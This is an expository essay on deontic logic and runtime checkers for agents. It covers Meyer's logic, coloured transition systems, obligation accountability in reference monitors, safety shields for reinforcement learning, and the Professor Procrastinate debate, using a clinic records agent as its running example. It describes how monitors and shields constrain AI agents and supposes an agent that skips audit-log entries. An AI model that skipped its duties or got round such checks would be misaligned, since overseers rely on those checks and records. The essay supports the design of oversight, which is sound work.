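An agent that has broken a rule still has to act, but Anglberger claims to have proved that in Meyer's logic, every action after a forbidden one is also forbidden: $F\alpha \to [\alpha]F\beta$. The proof relies on Meyer's algebra of actions, in which "doing $a$" means starting with $a$ and then doing anything. Doing $a$ and then $b$, written $a;b$, is therefore one way of doing $a$, so the algebra treats $a$ as the same action as a choice between $a$ and $a;b$. If one can replace the other in any formula, then forbidding $a$ also forbids $a;b$, and by the law for sequences, $b$ is forbidden after $a$.

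Meyer replies that his logic doesn't allow this replacement. It checks for a violation immediately after $a$, and whether the violation is still there after $b$ depends on $b$. This answers the proof, but Meyer acknowledges the narrower problem that any action that leaves an existing violation in place still counts as forbidden. In an example from Kulicki and colleagues, someone with an overdue debt would be forbidden to pay taxes, give flowers to a neighbour or repay part of the debt, because the debt would still be overdue afterwards.

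The clinic's agent would be in this position from 10:01, when it misses the deadline for its log entry. If $V$ stays true until the agent writes a late entry, every action available to it until 10:05 is forbidden, including opening another patient's file in an emergency.

In 1994 Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa proposed judging an action by how it changes the situation. This gives four cases:

| Before the action | After every way of doing it | Verdict |
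|---|---|---|
| No violation | Violation | Forbidden, and makes things worse |
| No violation | No violation | Permitted, and changes nothing |
| Violation | Violation | Forbidden, but changes nothing |
| Violation | No violation | Permitted, and makes things better |

Giving flowers while in debt is now in the third row, which a checker can treat more leniently than the first. However, an agent that emails a patient's file to a stranger while its log entry is overdue is in the third row too, because there was a violation before and there is one after. Using a separate constant for each norm fixes this. The email then leaves the audit violation as it was and adds a privacy violation, so it makes things worse with respect to the privacy rule. (Meyer and his colleagues also used several constants to represent Chisholm's puzzle, in which one duty depends on whether the agent meets another.)

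The scheme still has gaps. An action that may or may not cause a violation fits none of the four rows, because each row requires every way of doing the action to have the same result. Repaying half the debt also gets the same verdict as giving flowers, although partial repayment is clearly better.

Anglberger deals with partial improvements by grading violations from $V_1$ to $V_n$, where any violation of one degree is also a violation of every lower degree. He compares this to prison, where anyone who has to stay $n$ days also has to stay $n-1$. An action is forbidden if it meets three conditions:

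1. It may lead to a violation.
2. The agent can refrain from it.
3. For some degree $k$, every way of doing the action leads to a violation of degree $k$, while refraining from it might not.

His example is a pilot who can't prevent a crash. Crash-landing may save some passengers, and doing nothing will kill them all, so only doing nothing is forbidden. The same test applies to the debt. Suppose someone owes £20,000 and has £10,000 to spend, and let the degree of violation be the number of thousands of pounds overdue. Spending the money on a car leaves a violation of degree 20, while repaying £10,000 would reduce it to 10, so only buying the car is forbidden.

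However, the third condition compares best cases. If one way of doing an action leads to no violation, the condition fails for every $k$, and the action isn't forbidden. The unreliable gateway would therefore pass this test, as it passed Meyer's.

### Coloured transition systems

Marek Sergot and Robert Craven combined judgments about states with judgments about actions. In their coloured transition systems, acceptable states and transitions are green and unacceptable ones are red. The green-green-green constraint links the two sets of colours by requiring a green transition from a green state to lead to a green state, so any transition from a green state to a red one must be red.

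The constraint keeps Meyer's idea that an action with a bad result is bad, but applies it only when the agent starts from an acceptable state. Someone already in debt can therefore give flowers to a neighbour without making a red transition, even though they are still in debt afterwards. A transition can also be red even if it leads to an acceptable state, because each transition has its own colour.

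Sergot and Craven treated the constraint as part of the definition, so a system that broke it was not well formed. Kulicki and colleagues, including Sergot and Craven, make it optional. A designer first states norms for actions and for states. Anything that no norm colours red stays green, so whatever is not forbidden is allowed. The constraint then gives each transition a second, stricter colour. The first colour remains visible, so the designer can tell whether a transition is red because of a norm on the action or because of where it leads.

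Their main example is a building contract, which requires the builder to finish by a deadline and to follow safety rules on the way. It has three norms. Unsafe actions are red, a state is red if the deadline has passed and the work is not done, and a state is red if there has been an accident. The builder starts in a green state, before the deadline, with the work unfinished and no accident. To keep the model small, a single action takes the builder past the deadline, and there are five possible transitions:

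| Action | Resulting state | Colour from the norm on actions | Colour with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Work done (green) | Green | Green |
| Safe | Work not done (red) | Green | Red |
| Unsafe | Work done (green) | Red | Red |
| Unsafe | Work not done (red) | Red | Red |
| Unsafe | Accident, work not done (red) | Red | Red |

Without the constraint, the builder only has to act safely, so either safe transition is permitted. With it, the only green transition is the one in which the builder acts safely and finishes the work. This result requires both kinds of norm, because the norm on actions alone would permit the builder to work safely and never finish, and the norms on states alone would permit the builder to work recklessly, as long as the work was finished and nobody happened to be hurt.

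The builder chooses between safe and unsafe work, not between rows of the table. Both of the safe rows begin with the same action in the same state. In the logic of Kulicki and colleagues, a type of action is permitted if at least one green transition is of that type, so safe work is permitted even with the constraint. If a checker required every transition of that type to be green, nothing would be permitted on the building site. This is again Shi's distinction between admitting and ensuring, which colouring the transitions doesn't resolve. Kulicki and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable for a norm to forbid an unsafe action only if it happens to cause an accident. They leave that question for work on "absence of moral luck", a principle that might be required of a good set of norms.

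The constraint also gives no guidance to an agent that starts in a red state, as Kulicki and colleagues show with the £20,000 debt. Whether the debtor buys the car or repays £10,000, some debt remains overdue, so all the states are red and the constraint doesn't apply. Both actions are therefore classed as green, which is too lenient, whereas Meyer's original definition would forbid both.

They consider a supplementary constraint for recovering from bad states. If the agent could take a green transition from a red state to a green one, any transition from that red state to another red state is red. They regard this as more open to challenge than the original constraint, especially where there are several agents. It also wouldn't help with the debtor, who can't reach a green state in one step. That case can be handled with an explicit norm that anyone with an overdue debt and money to spend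 must not avoid paying. With that norm, buying the car is red and the partial repayment is green. This seems to be the right way to handle such cases, but somebody has to anticipate them and write the norm.

### A pending duty is not yet a violation

All these tests depend on recognising a bad state when the agent reaches it. On the building site, a state with unfinished work is red only once the deadline passes. A model with more states before the deadline could include one in which an hour remains but the work needs a week. None of the three norms would colour that state red, so a safe action that led to it would be green under the constraint.

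In an example from Canavotto and Giordani, two Italian children, Sara and Luca, leave home at 7:30 and have to be at school before 8:00. It takes them two minutes to get from the school gate to their classroom.

| Way of travelling | At the gate | In the classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Car, over the speed limit | 7:40 | 7:42 |
| Car, within the speed limit | 7:45 | 7:47 |
| Bicycle | 7:50 | 7:52 |
| On foot | 8:00 | 8:02 |

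In this analysis, an action is permitted if it can lead to a state that violates no norms. Arriving at the gate at 7:40 is a violation, because the children's father has broken the speed limit, and so is reaching the classroom at 8:02. Standing at the gate at 8:00 violates nothing, so walking to school is permitted, even though the children can't avoid being late from there.

Checking the second step as well doesn't necessarily catch the problem. Canavotto and Giordani want their logic to guide agents even when no clean state is within reach, so they also permit an action that leads to one of the best states available. This rule is sensible at 8:00, when the best the children can do is go straight to the classroom. But under their definition for courses of action, walking to school and then going to the classroom is therefore permitted from start to finish, even though the children could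 still have taken their bicycles at 7:30.

The clinic's agent faces the same problem at 10:00. Opening the file passes both Meyer's test and Segerberg's stricter one, because neither an open file nor a server timeout is a violation. In the table of four cases, it counts as an action that changes nothing, and in a coloured transition system it leads from one green state to another, even though a violation is unavoidable afterwards.

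Under Meyer's laws for sequences, opening the file and then writing the entry during maintenance is forbidden, and so is opening it and then letting the deadline pass. Opening the file is still permitted, because permission for a single action is defined in a way that doesn't depend on what the agent can do next. A designer could instead colour a state red whenever it contains a pending duty that the agent can't lawfully meet. The green-green-green constraint would then forbid the agent to open the file at 10:00, but the checker would have to look further ahead than the next state to apply that colour.

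## How can a checker tell whether a new duty can be met?

A checker can refuse the records agent's request at 10:00 only if it can predict that the log entry will be impossible a minute later. Computer-security researchers met the same problem in office software, where a component called a reference monitor rules on access requests. In their 2006 paper *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations*, Irwin, Yu and Winsborough asked when a reference monitor should grant a request that creates a duty.

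Each of their rules gives an action, a condition and the duties that result:

$$\text{action}(\text{subject}, \text{objects}) \leftarrow \text{condition} : \text{duties}$$

A duty consists of a subject, an action, the objects involved and a time window $[t_s, t_e]$. If the agent opens a file at second $t$, the clinic's rules become:

$$\text{open}(\text{agent}, \text{file}) \leftarrow \text{true} : \{(\text{agent}, \text{log}, \text{file}, [t, t+60])\}$$
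$$\text{log}(\text{agent}, \text{file}) \leftarrow \neg\text{maintenance} : \emptyset$$

The format forbids an action unless some rule for it has a true condition. The duties can fall on someone other than the person who acts. In one example, a system for reviewing conference papers, the program chair assigns a paper and the reviewer must then submit a review by a fixed date.

A reference monitor can block a forbidden action, but it can't make a person perform a required one. It can only detect that the person has missed the deadline, which is why Irwin and colleagues insist that every duty have a deadline. At most, the system can guarantee that people will be *able* to perform their duties.

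### Between pessimism and optimism

Whether someone can perform a duty often depends on what other people do in the meantime. A pessimistic monitor refuses a request if any possible course of events would make the resulting duty impossible to perform. Most systems have an administrator who can revoke anyone's rights at any time, so this monitor would refuse almost every request that carries a duty. Irwin and colleagues imagine a chief executive who can't edit a file because the board might dismiss her within five minutes.

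An optimistic monitor grants the request if any possible course of events would let the person perform the duty. A mailroom employee could then take on a duty that only the chief executive has the rights to perform, because the board might make him chief executive within five minutes.

Irwin and colleagues instead assume that everyone performs their existing duties and does nothing else. A state is accountable if, on that assumption, everyone with a pending duty will be authorized to perform it. If a state is accountable, the first person to miss a duty can't blame a lack of permission.

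The "nothing else" part is workable even though people do plenty of things that nobody requires of them. Each voluntary action reaches the monitor as a separate request, and the monitor can examine its effects then. For example, when the chief executive asks to edit the file, the monitor doesn't need to predict her dismissal, because it can check for unfinished duties when the board asks to remove her rights.

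This works well when every relevant action goes through the monitor, but less well when events such as server crashes can happen without the monitor's approval. The future work listed in *Obligations that Require and Affect Authorizations*, the slides of a 2008 talk by Winsborough, Irwin and Yu, includes events that the system can't prevent.

### Strong and weak accountability

The idea has two main versions, which differ in how much of the time window must be usable. In both, the people involved may perform their duties in any order and at any time their windows allow.

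- A state is **strongly accountable** if, whatever timing they choose, each person is authorized to perform a pending duty at every moment of its window.
- A state is **weakly accountable** if, whatever timing they choose, each person whose duty is still pending at its deadline is authorized to perform it then.

Suppose Alice must read a file between times 10 and 20 but doesn't yet have the right to read it. Bob must grant her that right between times 5 and 15. The state is not strongly accountable, because Alice may try to read the file at 12 while Bob, without neglecting his duty, waits until 14 to grant the right. It is weakly accountable, because Bob must grant the right by 15, which leaves Alice time to read the file before 20. Irwin and colleagues recommend strong accountability for a company with flexible hours, where the system can't predict when employees will be free, and suggest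 that weak accountability could be enough on a military base.

The difference matters for the records agent too. Suppose the maintenance is a shorter job that ends 90 seconds after the doctor asks for the file. Counting seconds from the request, and ignoring the time it takes to open a file or write an entry, the possibilities include:

| File opened at second | Entry due by second | When the agent may write it | Weakly accountable? | Strongly accountable? |
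|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | At no time before the deadline | No | No |
| 40 | 100 | From second 90 | Yes | No |
| 90 | 150 | At any time | Yes | Yes |

A lookup would permit all three openings. The earliest one that leaves the system in a weakly accountable state is at second 30, because the log entry would then fall due just as maintenance ends. A useful checker would therefore return an instruction to wait 30 seconds. Requiring strong accountability would make the doctor wait 90 seconds, with no benefit if the program can hold the entry until the log is available.

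Even the weak version can be too strict for such a program. Suppose a second round of maintenance runs from second 95 to second 120. If the agent opens the file at second 40, it can write the entry between seconds 90 and 95, but the log is closed at the deadline, so the state isn't even weakly accountable. Irwin and colleagues mention, but don't develop, a third version that requires only that the person can act at some moment in the window. They thought it unsuitable for ordinary users, who would have to discover that moment before it passed, but possibly suitable for automated agents that can keep trying. It seems the most natural of the three for an agent that knows the schedule and controls its own timing.

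### Three checks on every request

If the current state is accountable, the monitor has to determine whether it will still be accountable after the requested action. Winsborough and colleagues divide this into three checks:

1. Will the people who receive the new duties be authorized to perform them?
2. Does the action itself interfere with existing duties?
3. Do the new duties interfere with existing ones?

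Opening the file at second 0 fails the first check. For the other two checks, suppose the agent opened the file at second 40 and must write an entry by second 100, with no second round of maintenance planned. If a technician asks to extend the current maintenance to second 120, the request fails the second check because the extension would remove the agent's only chance to write it.

Suppose a nurse asks to file a fault report, and the clinic's rules require the technician to respond by taking the log offline for an hour, starting no later than second 95. Filing the report doesn't itself affect the log, but the technician could take the log offline before the agent has written its entry, so the request fails the third check.

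In both of these cases, the agent whose duty is at risk hasn't asked for anything. A checker that checks only the agent's own requests can keep it from taking on impossible duties, but can't stop others from later making the duties it already has impossible.

The monitor can do more than refuse a request that fails the check. If Bob wants to delete Alice's account while she has duties pending, Irwin and colleagues suggest that the system could transfer her duties to Bob or cancel them. Pontual (2011), in *Practical User Obligation Systems That Affect and Depend on Authorizations*, tested a planning program that searches for extra actions that would make a refused request acceptable, though it could handle only fairly small problems. Accountability can also fail without a bad request, when someone misses a duty that other duties depend on. *On the Management of User Obligations* describes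 ways for an administrator to find the affected duties and restore accountability.

### How hard the check is

If rules can contain arbitrary conditions and actions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a state is accountable. Irwin and colleagues prove this with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. In their construction, someone has a duty to advance the machine by one step, and doing so creates a duty to advance it again at the next clock tick. Once the machine halts, nobody is allowed to advance it, so the latest duty cannot be met. The initial state is therefore accountable exactly when the machine runs forever.

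The problem becomes easy under three assumptions:

- **Monotonicity.** Once someone is authorized to take an action, they remain authorized.
- **No cascading duties.** Performing a duty never creates another duty.
- **Commutativity.** If two actions are both authorized, the order in which people take them doesn't affect the result. (The 2008 slides add that authorization must not depend on the time of the request.)

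Checking weak accountability takes $O(nm)$ time, where $n$ is the number of pending duties and $m$ is the number of rules. Because no action can remove an authorization, the worst case for each duty is that everyone else leaves their duties until the last moment. The checker only has to simulate that one schedule and see whether every duty can be performed at its deadline.

Strong accountability takes $O(n^2m)$ time because the worst case is different for each duty. For each of the $n$ duties, the checker checks the case where the person tries to perform it at the start of its window, when the only other duties certain to be complete are those whose deadlines have passed.

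Dropping any one of the three assumptions makes both versions co-NP-hard. They are then at least as hard as proving that a logical formula can't be satisfied, a problem with no known method that is fast in every case. A single bad schedule shows that a state isn't accountable, but there may be a huge number of schedules to search. For example, ten duties that share a window can be performed in more than 3.6 million orders.

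Irwin and colleagues' proof for monotonicity shows how this search can become difficult. In it, several duties each require someone to cross certain items off a list. A further duty becomes impossible if the list is empty after exactly $k$ of the others have been fulfilled. The checker therefore has to determine whether some $k$ of those duties together cover the whole list. This is the set-covering problem, a standard example of a hard search.

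Monotonicity is also the least realistic of the assumptions, since organizations revoke rights all the time. Irwin and colleagues therefore studied a more specific model that does without it, the access matrix, which records who holds which rights over which objects. Performing a duty in this model can grant or revoke rights but can't create further duties. The results, as corrected in the 2008 slides, are:

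| Model | Weak accountability | Strong accountability |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| All three assumptions | $O(nm)$ | $O(n^2m)$ |
| Only two of the assumptions | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Access matrix, no cascading duties | co-NP-hard | $O(n^4m^2)$ |

(In the last row, $m$ is the size of the whole policy.)

In the access matrix, weak accountability is harder to check than strong accountability. If a state is strongly accountable and one duty has to wait for another, their windows can't overlap, so the checker knows which comes first. Weak accountability allows the windows to overlap, so the checker has to work out which orders are possible, and this can depend on the order of other duties.

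The corrections concern this model. The 2006 conference paper's algorithm for strong accountability rejected some accountable states, though it never accepted an unaccountable one. Suppose an action requires either of two rights. One pending duty replaces the first right with the second, and another does the reverse. The person always holds one of the rights, but an algorithm that tests each separately will miss this because neither is guaranteed. The algorithm for weak accountability promised in the 2006 paper had the same kind of flaw. A checker with this flaw refuses some harmless requests, which is usually better for a security system than allowing harmful ones.

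The clinic's problem is still easy, even though its maintenance schedule violates monotonicity because the agent loses the right to write to the log whenever maintenance begins. Hardness results describe the worst cases of a whole class of systems. The clinic has one agent, one duty and a known schedule, so the checker only needs to compare two times.

### Duties that create duties

A duty is harder to check when meeting it creates another duty. Suppose writing a log entry obliges a supervisor to countersign it, and countersigning obliges an archivist to file it. Before allowing the agent to open a file that requires a log entry, the checker would have to check whether every duty in the chain can be met.

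A chain of duties may never end. If filing the entry involved opening the patient's file, it would create a duty to write another entry, and so on indefinitely. The proof of undecidability represents a Turing machine as a chain of this kind.

Chains can also branch. If two rules authorize the same action but create different duties, the checker must consider both outcomes each time the action is used. Irwin and colleagues use this to encode a logical formula. Each of $n$ duties can be performed under either of two rules, and the choice determines whether a variable stays false or a new duty arises to make it true. A final duty is impossible if the formula is true. The checker may have to consider $2^n$ combinations, which is over a million for 20 duties. Pontual proves a similar result for a system in which people's rights depend on their roles, by showing that a checker able to handle branching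 chains could also find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once.

Timing makes this harder because the window for each new duty may depend on when someone performs the previous one. Suppose each person in the chain has 60 seconds from the moment the previous person finishes. If the agent opens the file at second 0, it may write the entry at any time up to second 60, the supervisor may countersign up to second 120, and the archivist may file up to second 180. Strong accountability requires each of them to be authorized throughout the period in which they might have to act. That period grows with each duty in the chain, which makes it more likely to include a maintenance job or shift change.

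Pontual makes chains manageable with three restrictions. Only one rule may authorize each action in a chain, the rules may not contain cycles, and each new window starts from the deadline of the previous duty rather than from when someone performs it. The third restriction is easy to adopt when writing rules. In the example, the supervisor's window would run from second 60 to second 120, no matter when the agent wrote its entry. Duties that repeat forever, such as a weekly inspection, are also manageable, because the combined pattern of several such duties eventually repeats, so the checker only has to examine a finite part of it.

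### Measured running times

An $O(n^4m^2)$ algorithm could be far too slow for a component that must answer every request. Pontual, Chowdhury and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Toward practical authorization-dependent user obligation systems* that maintaining accountability in a reference monitor is reasonable for many applications. Pontual's 2011 dissertation gives detailed measurements made on an ordinary computer of the time.

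For a system with 1,000 users and 100,000 pending duties, checking whether one more duty would preserve strong accountability took 5–7 milliseconds with role-based rights and 70–90 milliseconds with an access matrix. Checking all the duties from scratch took about 55 milliseconds with role-based rights and 350 milliseconds with an access matrix. When a single action triggered restricted chains containing 1,000 further duties, the check took at most 110 milliseconds with role-based rights.

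The time needed to check weak accountability was less predictable, as its complexity suggests. In one test with 100 duties, a straightforward search took a thousandth of a second when 2% of the possible pairs of duties overlapped in time and 179 seconds when 6% did. At 19%, it did not finish within an hour. An optimized version that first splits the duties into independent groups took less than a thousandth of a second in all three cases, but this advantage disappears when many overlapping duties depend on one another. Since strong accountability implies weak accountability, Pontual suggests running the fast check for the strong version first.

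These times are encouraging, but the test cases were artificial. No real system of this kind was in use, so Pontual wrote sets of 50 duties by hand and copied them for different users until there were enough. Duties copied across users probably interfere with each other less than the duties of people who work together. Even so, a check that takes a few milliseconds could become much slower and still be fast enough, especially for an agent with ten pending duties instead of 100,000.

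### The same problem as a game

Accountability concerns whether people can perform a given set of duties. Researchers who study the control of machines have a more general method, which covers any rule whose violation shows up at a definite moment. They treat the problem as a safety game between the agent, which chooses an action at each step, and its environment, which chooses among the action's possible outcomes. The agent wins if it never enters a bad state.

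Let $F$ be the set of states that contain no violation, and let $T(s,a)$ be the set of states to which action $a$ might lead from state $s$. The method repeatedly removes states from which the agent can't be sure of staying safe:

1. Start with $W_0 = F$.
2. Keep a state only if it offers at least one action whose every outcome is in the current set: $W_{i+1} = \{s \in W_i : T(s,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some } a\}$.
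3. Repeat the second step until no more states drop out, and call the result $W$.
4. In each state $s$ of $W$, permit exactly those actions $a$ for which $T(s,a) \subseteq W$.

The winning region $W$ is the largest set of safe states in which the agent always has an action that is certain to keep it inside the set.

For the records agent, let $(d, r)$ be a state in which a file is open, $d$ seconds remain to write the entry, and $r$ seconds of maintenance remain. Suppose time moves in ten-second steps. Opening the file at second 0 leads to $(60, 90)$. If the agent waits, it passes through $(50, 80)$, $(40, 70)$ and so on to $(0, 30)$.

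The first round removes $(0, 30)$, because writing the entry would break the maintenance rule and waiting would miss the deadline. The second round removes $(10, 40)$, where the only lawful action is to wait and waiting leads to $(0, 30)$. Later rounds continue backwards in this way until the seventh removes $(60, 90)$. The agent therefore may not open the file at second 0, even though the server might time out and do no harm, because an action is permitted only if *all* its outcomes are in $W$.

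Opening the file at second 40 leads to $(60, 50)$. After waiting five steps, the agent is in $(10, 0)$ and can write the entry, so $(60, 50)$ stays in $W$. If no further maintenance is due, a state $(d, r)$ belongs to $W$ exactly when $d \geq r$.

Like the one-step test, the fourth step checks only the next state. It works better because $W$ excludes every state from which a violation might be unavoidable, including states where nothing has gone wrong yet. It also handles the second round of maintenance, from second 95 to second 120. The agent may open the file at second 40 because it can write the entry between the two rounds, but it may not wait past the last opportunity to write.

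*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) calls the resulting set of permissions the maximally permissive winning strategy, because it allows every course of action that any other strategy guaranteed to stay safe would allow. A checker that permitted anything more would lose that guarantee. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), computing the set takes time proportional to the number of states in the model.

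### What the environment may do

The guarantee depends on which moves the environment can make in the model. If maintenance can overrun by up to 20 seconds, it could end as late as second 110, so the agent must wait until second 50 to open the file. If maintenance could begin without warning and last for more than a minute, the agent could never open a file, because maintenance might always begin just afterward. As with the chief executive and the board, the problem is that the method gives an unlikely outcome as much weight as a likely one.

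If technicians have a duty to give 60 seconds' notice of any maintenance, the model can likewise leave out maintenance without notice. The agent may then open a file whenever the log is available and no maintenance is about to start, because it can write its entry at once if a notice arrives. If a technician breaks the rule, the agent may miss its deadline, but the technician is at fault.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build this into the definition of the game. They combine the rules with a simplified model of how the environment can behave. If the environment does something the model rules out, the agent wins. The agent therefore only has to stay safe in an environment that behaves as the model describes, just as accountability ensures only that people can perform their duties if others perform theirs.

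Their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Such a learner may try any action, so they place a shield between it and the environment. The shield computes $W$ in advance. At each step, it can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace the learner's choice only if it is unsafe. Bloem and others proposed shields for ordinary systems in 2015, and the version for learning appeared in 2018.

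One of the examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the controller must wait at least three seconds after opening or closing the inflow valve before changing it again, so opening the valve creates a duty to keep it open. Up to 2 liters can flow in each second while nothing flows out, so the tank may gain 6 liters before the controller is allowed to close the valve. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Nobody has to write that limit as a rule, because it follows from the other rules and the flow rates.

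Shielding is now an established technique. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviewed its guarantees and drawbacks for general computing readers, and researchers have extended it to settings with several agents and with delayed observations. Work by Cano and colleagues from August 2026 covers rules about how quickly something changes, such as limits on a car's acceleration. A car's position alone doesn't determine whether it can avoid a crash, since a car one meter from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast.

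### Deadlines as counters

As with the car, the state has to include some history before the game can handle a deadline. Cano and colleagues store a fixed number of past positions and prove that a shield needs at least that many. For a deadline such as "write an entry within 60 seconds", the only history needed is a counter that starts at 60 when the agent opens a file and falls by one each second. The deadline then becomes a rule about states, which forbids any state where the counter has run out and the entry is still missing.

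However, the counters greatly increase the number of states. With a tick every second, one duty can be in 62 conditions: not in force, or in force with anything from 60 seconds to none remaining. If the agent can have two files awaiting entries, the counters have $62^2 = 3{,}844$ combinations. For ten files there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$, and a method whose running time is proportional to the number of states is no longer fast. Coarser ticks reduce the number of states, as does merging states whose differences don't matter.

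Irwin and colleagues' algorithms avoid this growth because they work through a list of duties without enumerating states, which is how Pontual could handle 100,000 duties at once, but they restrict what the rules can contain. The accountability check looks more practical for an agent with many routine duties. The game is better suited to a few duties in an environment that can respond in several ways.

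### Duties without deadlines

Neither method works well for a rule that the agent must write an entry *eventually*. The game requires what Alshiekh and colleagues call a safety specification, meaning that every violation becomes definite at some point and nothing later can undo it. An agent that hasn't written its entry after a year might still write it the next day, so it never definitely breaks the rule. No state is therefore bad, and the game would let the agent wait forever.

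A checker can still detect some impossible duties of this kind. If the clinic is about to shut the log down permanently, an agent that opens a file after the shutdown can never write the entry. But even when the duty can be met, there is no longer a most permissive policy. A checker could let the agent wait up to one day before writing the entry, or two, or any other fixed number. Each of these policies ensures that the entry gets written, but a policy with a longer limit is always more permissive. A policy that allowed everything that any of them allows would never require the agent to write the entry.

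*Event Systems and Access Control* treats duties without deadlines as liveness properties, which require that something eventually happen, but notes that real-time deadlines may be more natural in some applications. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to a wider class of requirements that includes liveness. For most agents, a simpler solution is to give every duty a deadline, even a generous one. A deadline of a year would be a poor audit rule, but it would give the checker a date on which the agent could be in violation. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar. It keeps a ledger of the approved actions that a language-model agent has yet to carry out, and tests whether the agent completes them within a fixed horizon.

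## Should an agent assume that it will do its later duties?

Accountability ensures that agents can perform their duties, but not that they *will*. Suppose the audit log is open all day, but the clinic's records agent skips about one in three entries when it is busy. The agent can still write an entry after it opens a file, so a checker that tests only for accountability will let it open any number of files. A checker that also used the agent's past performance would predict about one violation for every three files the agent opens when busy.

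Moral philosophers have argued about the human version of this problem since the 1970s. They ask whether people should take their own predictable failures into account when deciding what to do.

### Professor Procrastinate

The standard case comes from a 1978 essay by Holly Goldman, who now publishes as Holly Smith. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. There are three possible outcomes:

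- If she agrees and does the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer.
- If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer.
- If she agrees and doesn't do the review, the student gets no offer.

Procrastinate is able to do the review. But if she agreed, she would freely choose not to do it. Should she agree?

Actualists think Procrastinate should decline. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter argued in 1986 that the value of an option is the value of what would actually happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do later. If Procrastinate agreed, the student would end up with nothing.

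Possibilists, including Patricia Greenspan, Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, think she should agree. On their view, an act is obligatory if it is part of the best course of action the agent can carry out over the rest of her life. Here, the best course is to agree and then do the review.

Both sides accept that Procrastinate could do the review but wouldn't. They disagree about which of these facts determines what she ought to do now.

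The main objection to possibilism is that following it can produce the worst outcome. If Procrastinate takes the possibilists' advice and agrees to do the review, the student gets no offer, and possibilists would recommend the same even if the student's life depended on the review. Possibilists reply by distinguishing unconditional duties from conditional ones. They say Procrastinate ought to agree and do the review, but *given that she won't do it*, she ought to decline. People often reason like this. Shea, in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, describes Claire, who always ends up at the spa next door when she sets out to visit her uncle in hospital. Claire should visit him, but since she won't, she should stay home and call.

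A related objection is that a friend who knew Procrastinate well would tell her to decline, which suggests that she ought to. Feldman replies that advisers must also do the best they can, and that this sometimes means giving false advice. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't say "turn right". A rule checker is much like the friend, because its verdict affects what the agent does. So even if possibilists are right about an agent's duties, it doesn't follow that a checker should approve the first step towards fulfilling them.

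Actualism, by contrast, lets people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student only because she is disposed to shirk it. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

Jackson and Pargetter partly avoid this objection by making duties relative to a set of options. Procrastinate ought to agree and do the review if we compare whole courses of action, but she ought to decline if we compare only agreeing with declining. She can't do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter point out that she can still do everything she ought to. If she agreed and did the review, it would be false that she would fail to do it after agreeing, so she would have had no duty to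 decline.

This reply is ingenious, but it has two drawbacks. Jackson and Pargetter have to reject the inference from $O(p \land q)$ to $O p$, which standard deontic logic allows, because they think Procrastinate ought to agree and do the review but deny that she ought to agree. Their view also gives a checker two answers and doesn't specify which to act on.

### A calculation

Participants in the debate usually assume there is a definite fact about what an agent would do. *Probabilism* proposes a solution for those who think free choice requires an open future. In either case, the designer of a checker will have at best an estimate of what the agent would do.

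Suppose that agreeing and doing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and agreeing and failing is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that Procrastinate does the review after agreeing, then the expected value of agreeing is

$$10p + 0(1-p) = 10p.$$

This is more than 5 only if $p$ is greater than $1/2$. The threshold depends on the stakes. If agreeing and failing is worth $-20$, agreeing is better only when $10p - 20(1-p) > 5$, so $p$ must be greater than $5/6$. Someone who keeps two commitments in three should agree in the first case and decline in the second.

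This is close to Shea's expected-value version of actualism, on which an agent should do something if doing it has a higher expected value than not doing it. On the corresponding version of possibilism, the agent should do whatever is part of the available sequence of acts with the highest expected value.

A possibilist would object that using $p$ treats Procrastinate's own choice as something outside her control. Zimmerman holds that what matters is what an agent can control, and Procrastinate controls whether she does the review. A possibilist can still allow for events she doesn't control, such as a 20% chance that her comments get lost and the student gets no offer. Agreeing and doing the review would then be worth 8, which is still more than 5, so she should agree, however lazy she is. It is also awkward that, under the calculation with $p$, Procrastinate no longer has to help if she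 lets her habits slip until $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

The actualist can answer that the student loses the job offer whether the comments get lost or Procrastinate never writes them. That seems a good reason to use $p$ when deciding what to do next, but it is a much worse reason to excuse Procrastinate for the low value of $p$.

### What the agent can secure now

Several philosophers have looked for a position between the two. Douglas Portmore's securitism (2011) counts a course of action as an option only if the agent can secure it now. Roughly, this means that she could now have intentions and attitudes that would lead her to carry it out, and that she could reasonably hold those attitudes. If someone would eat a healthy dinner tonight only if he irrationally believed that his life depended on it, he has no duty this afternoon to eat one.

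Securitism distinguishes two versions of Procrastinate's case. In one, she would put off the review no matter what she decided today. In the other, she would do the review if she decided today to agree and do it, but if she agreed, she would in fact have already decided to break her promise.

| Should she agree? | No decision today would get the review done | The right decision today would get it done |
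|---|---|---|
| Actualism | No | No |
| Securitism | No | Yes |
| Possibilism | Yes | Yes |

(The actualist answers compare agreeing with declining.)

Securitism is stricter than actualism with the insincere Procrastinate, which seems right, since she only has to make up her mind. But Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, argue that it still excuses some people too easily. Their example is Gabi, who has $500 and plans to buy a games console tomorrow. If she keeps the money until then, she could save three lives with it instead, just by deciding to. She wouldn't, though, and nothing she intends today will change that. Knowing this, she buys the console today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. Saving the three people isn't something she can secure today, so a view that considers only what she can secure implies that she has no duty today to save them.

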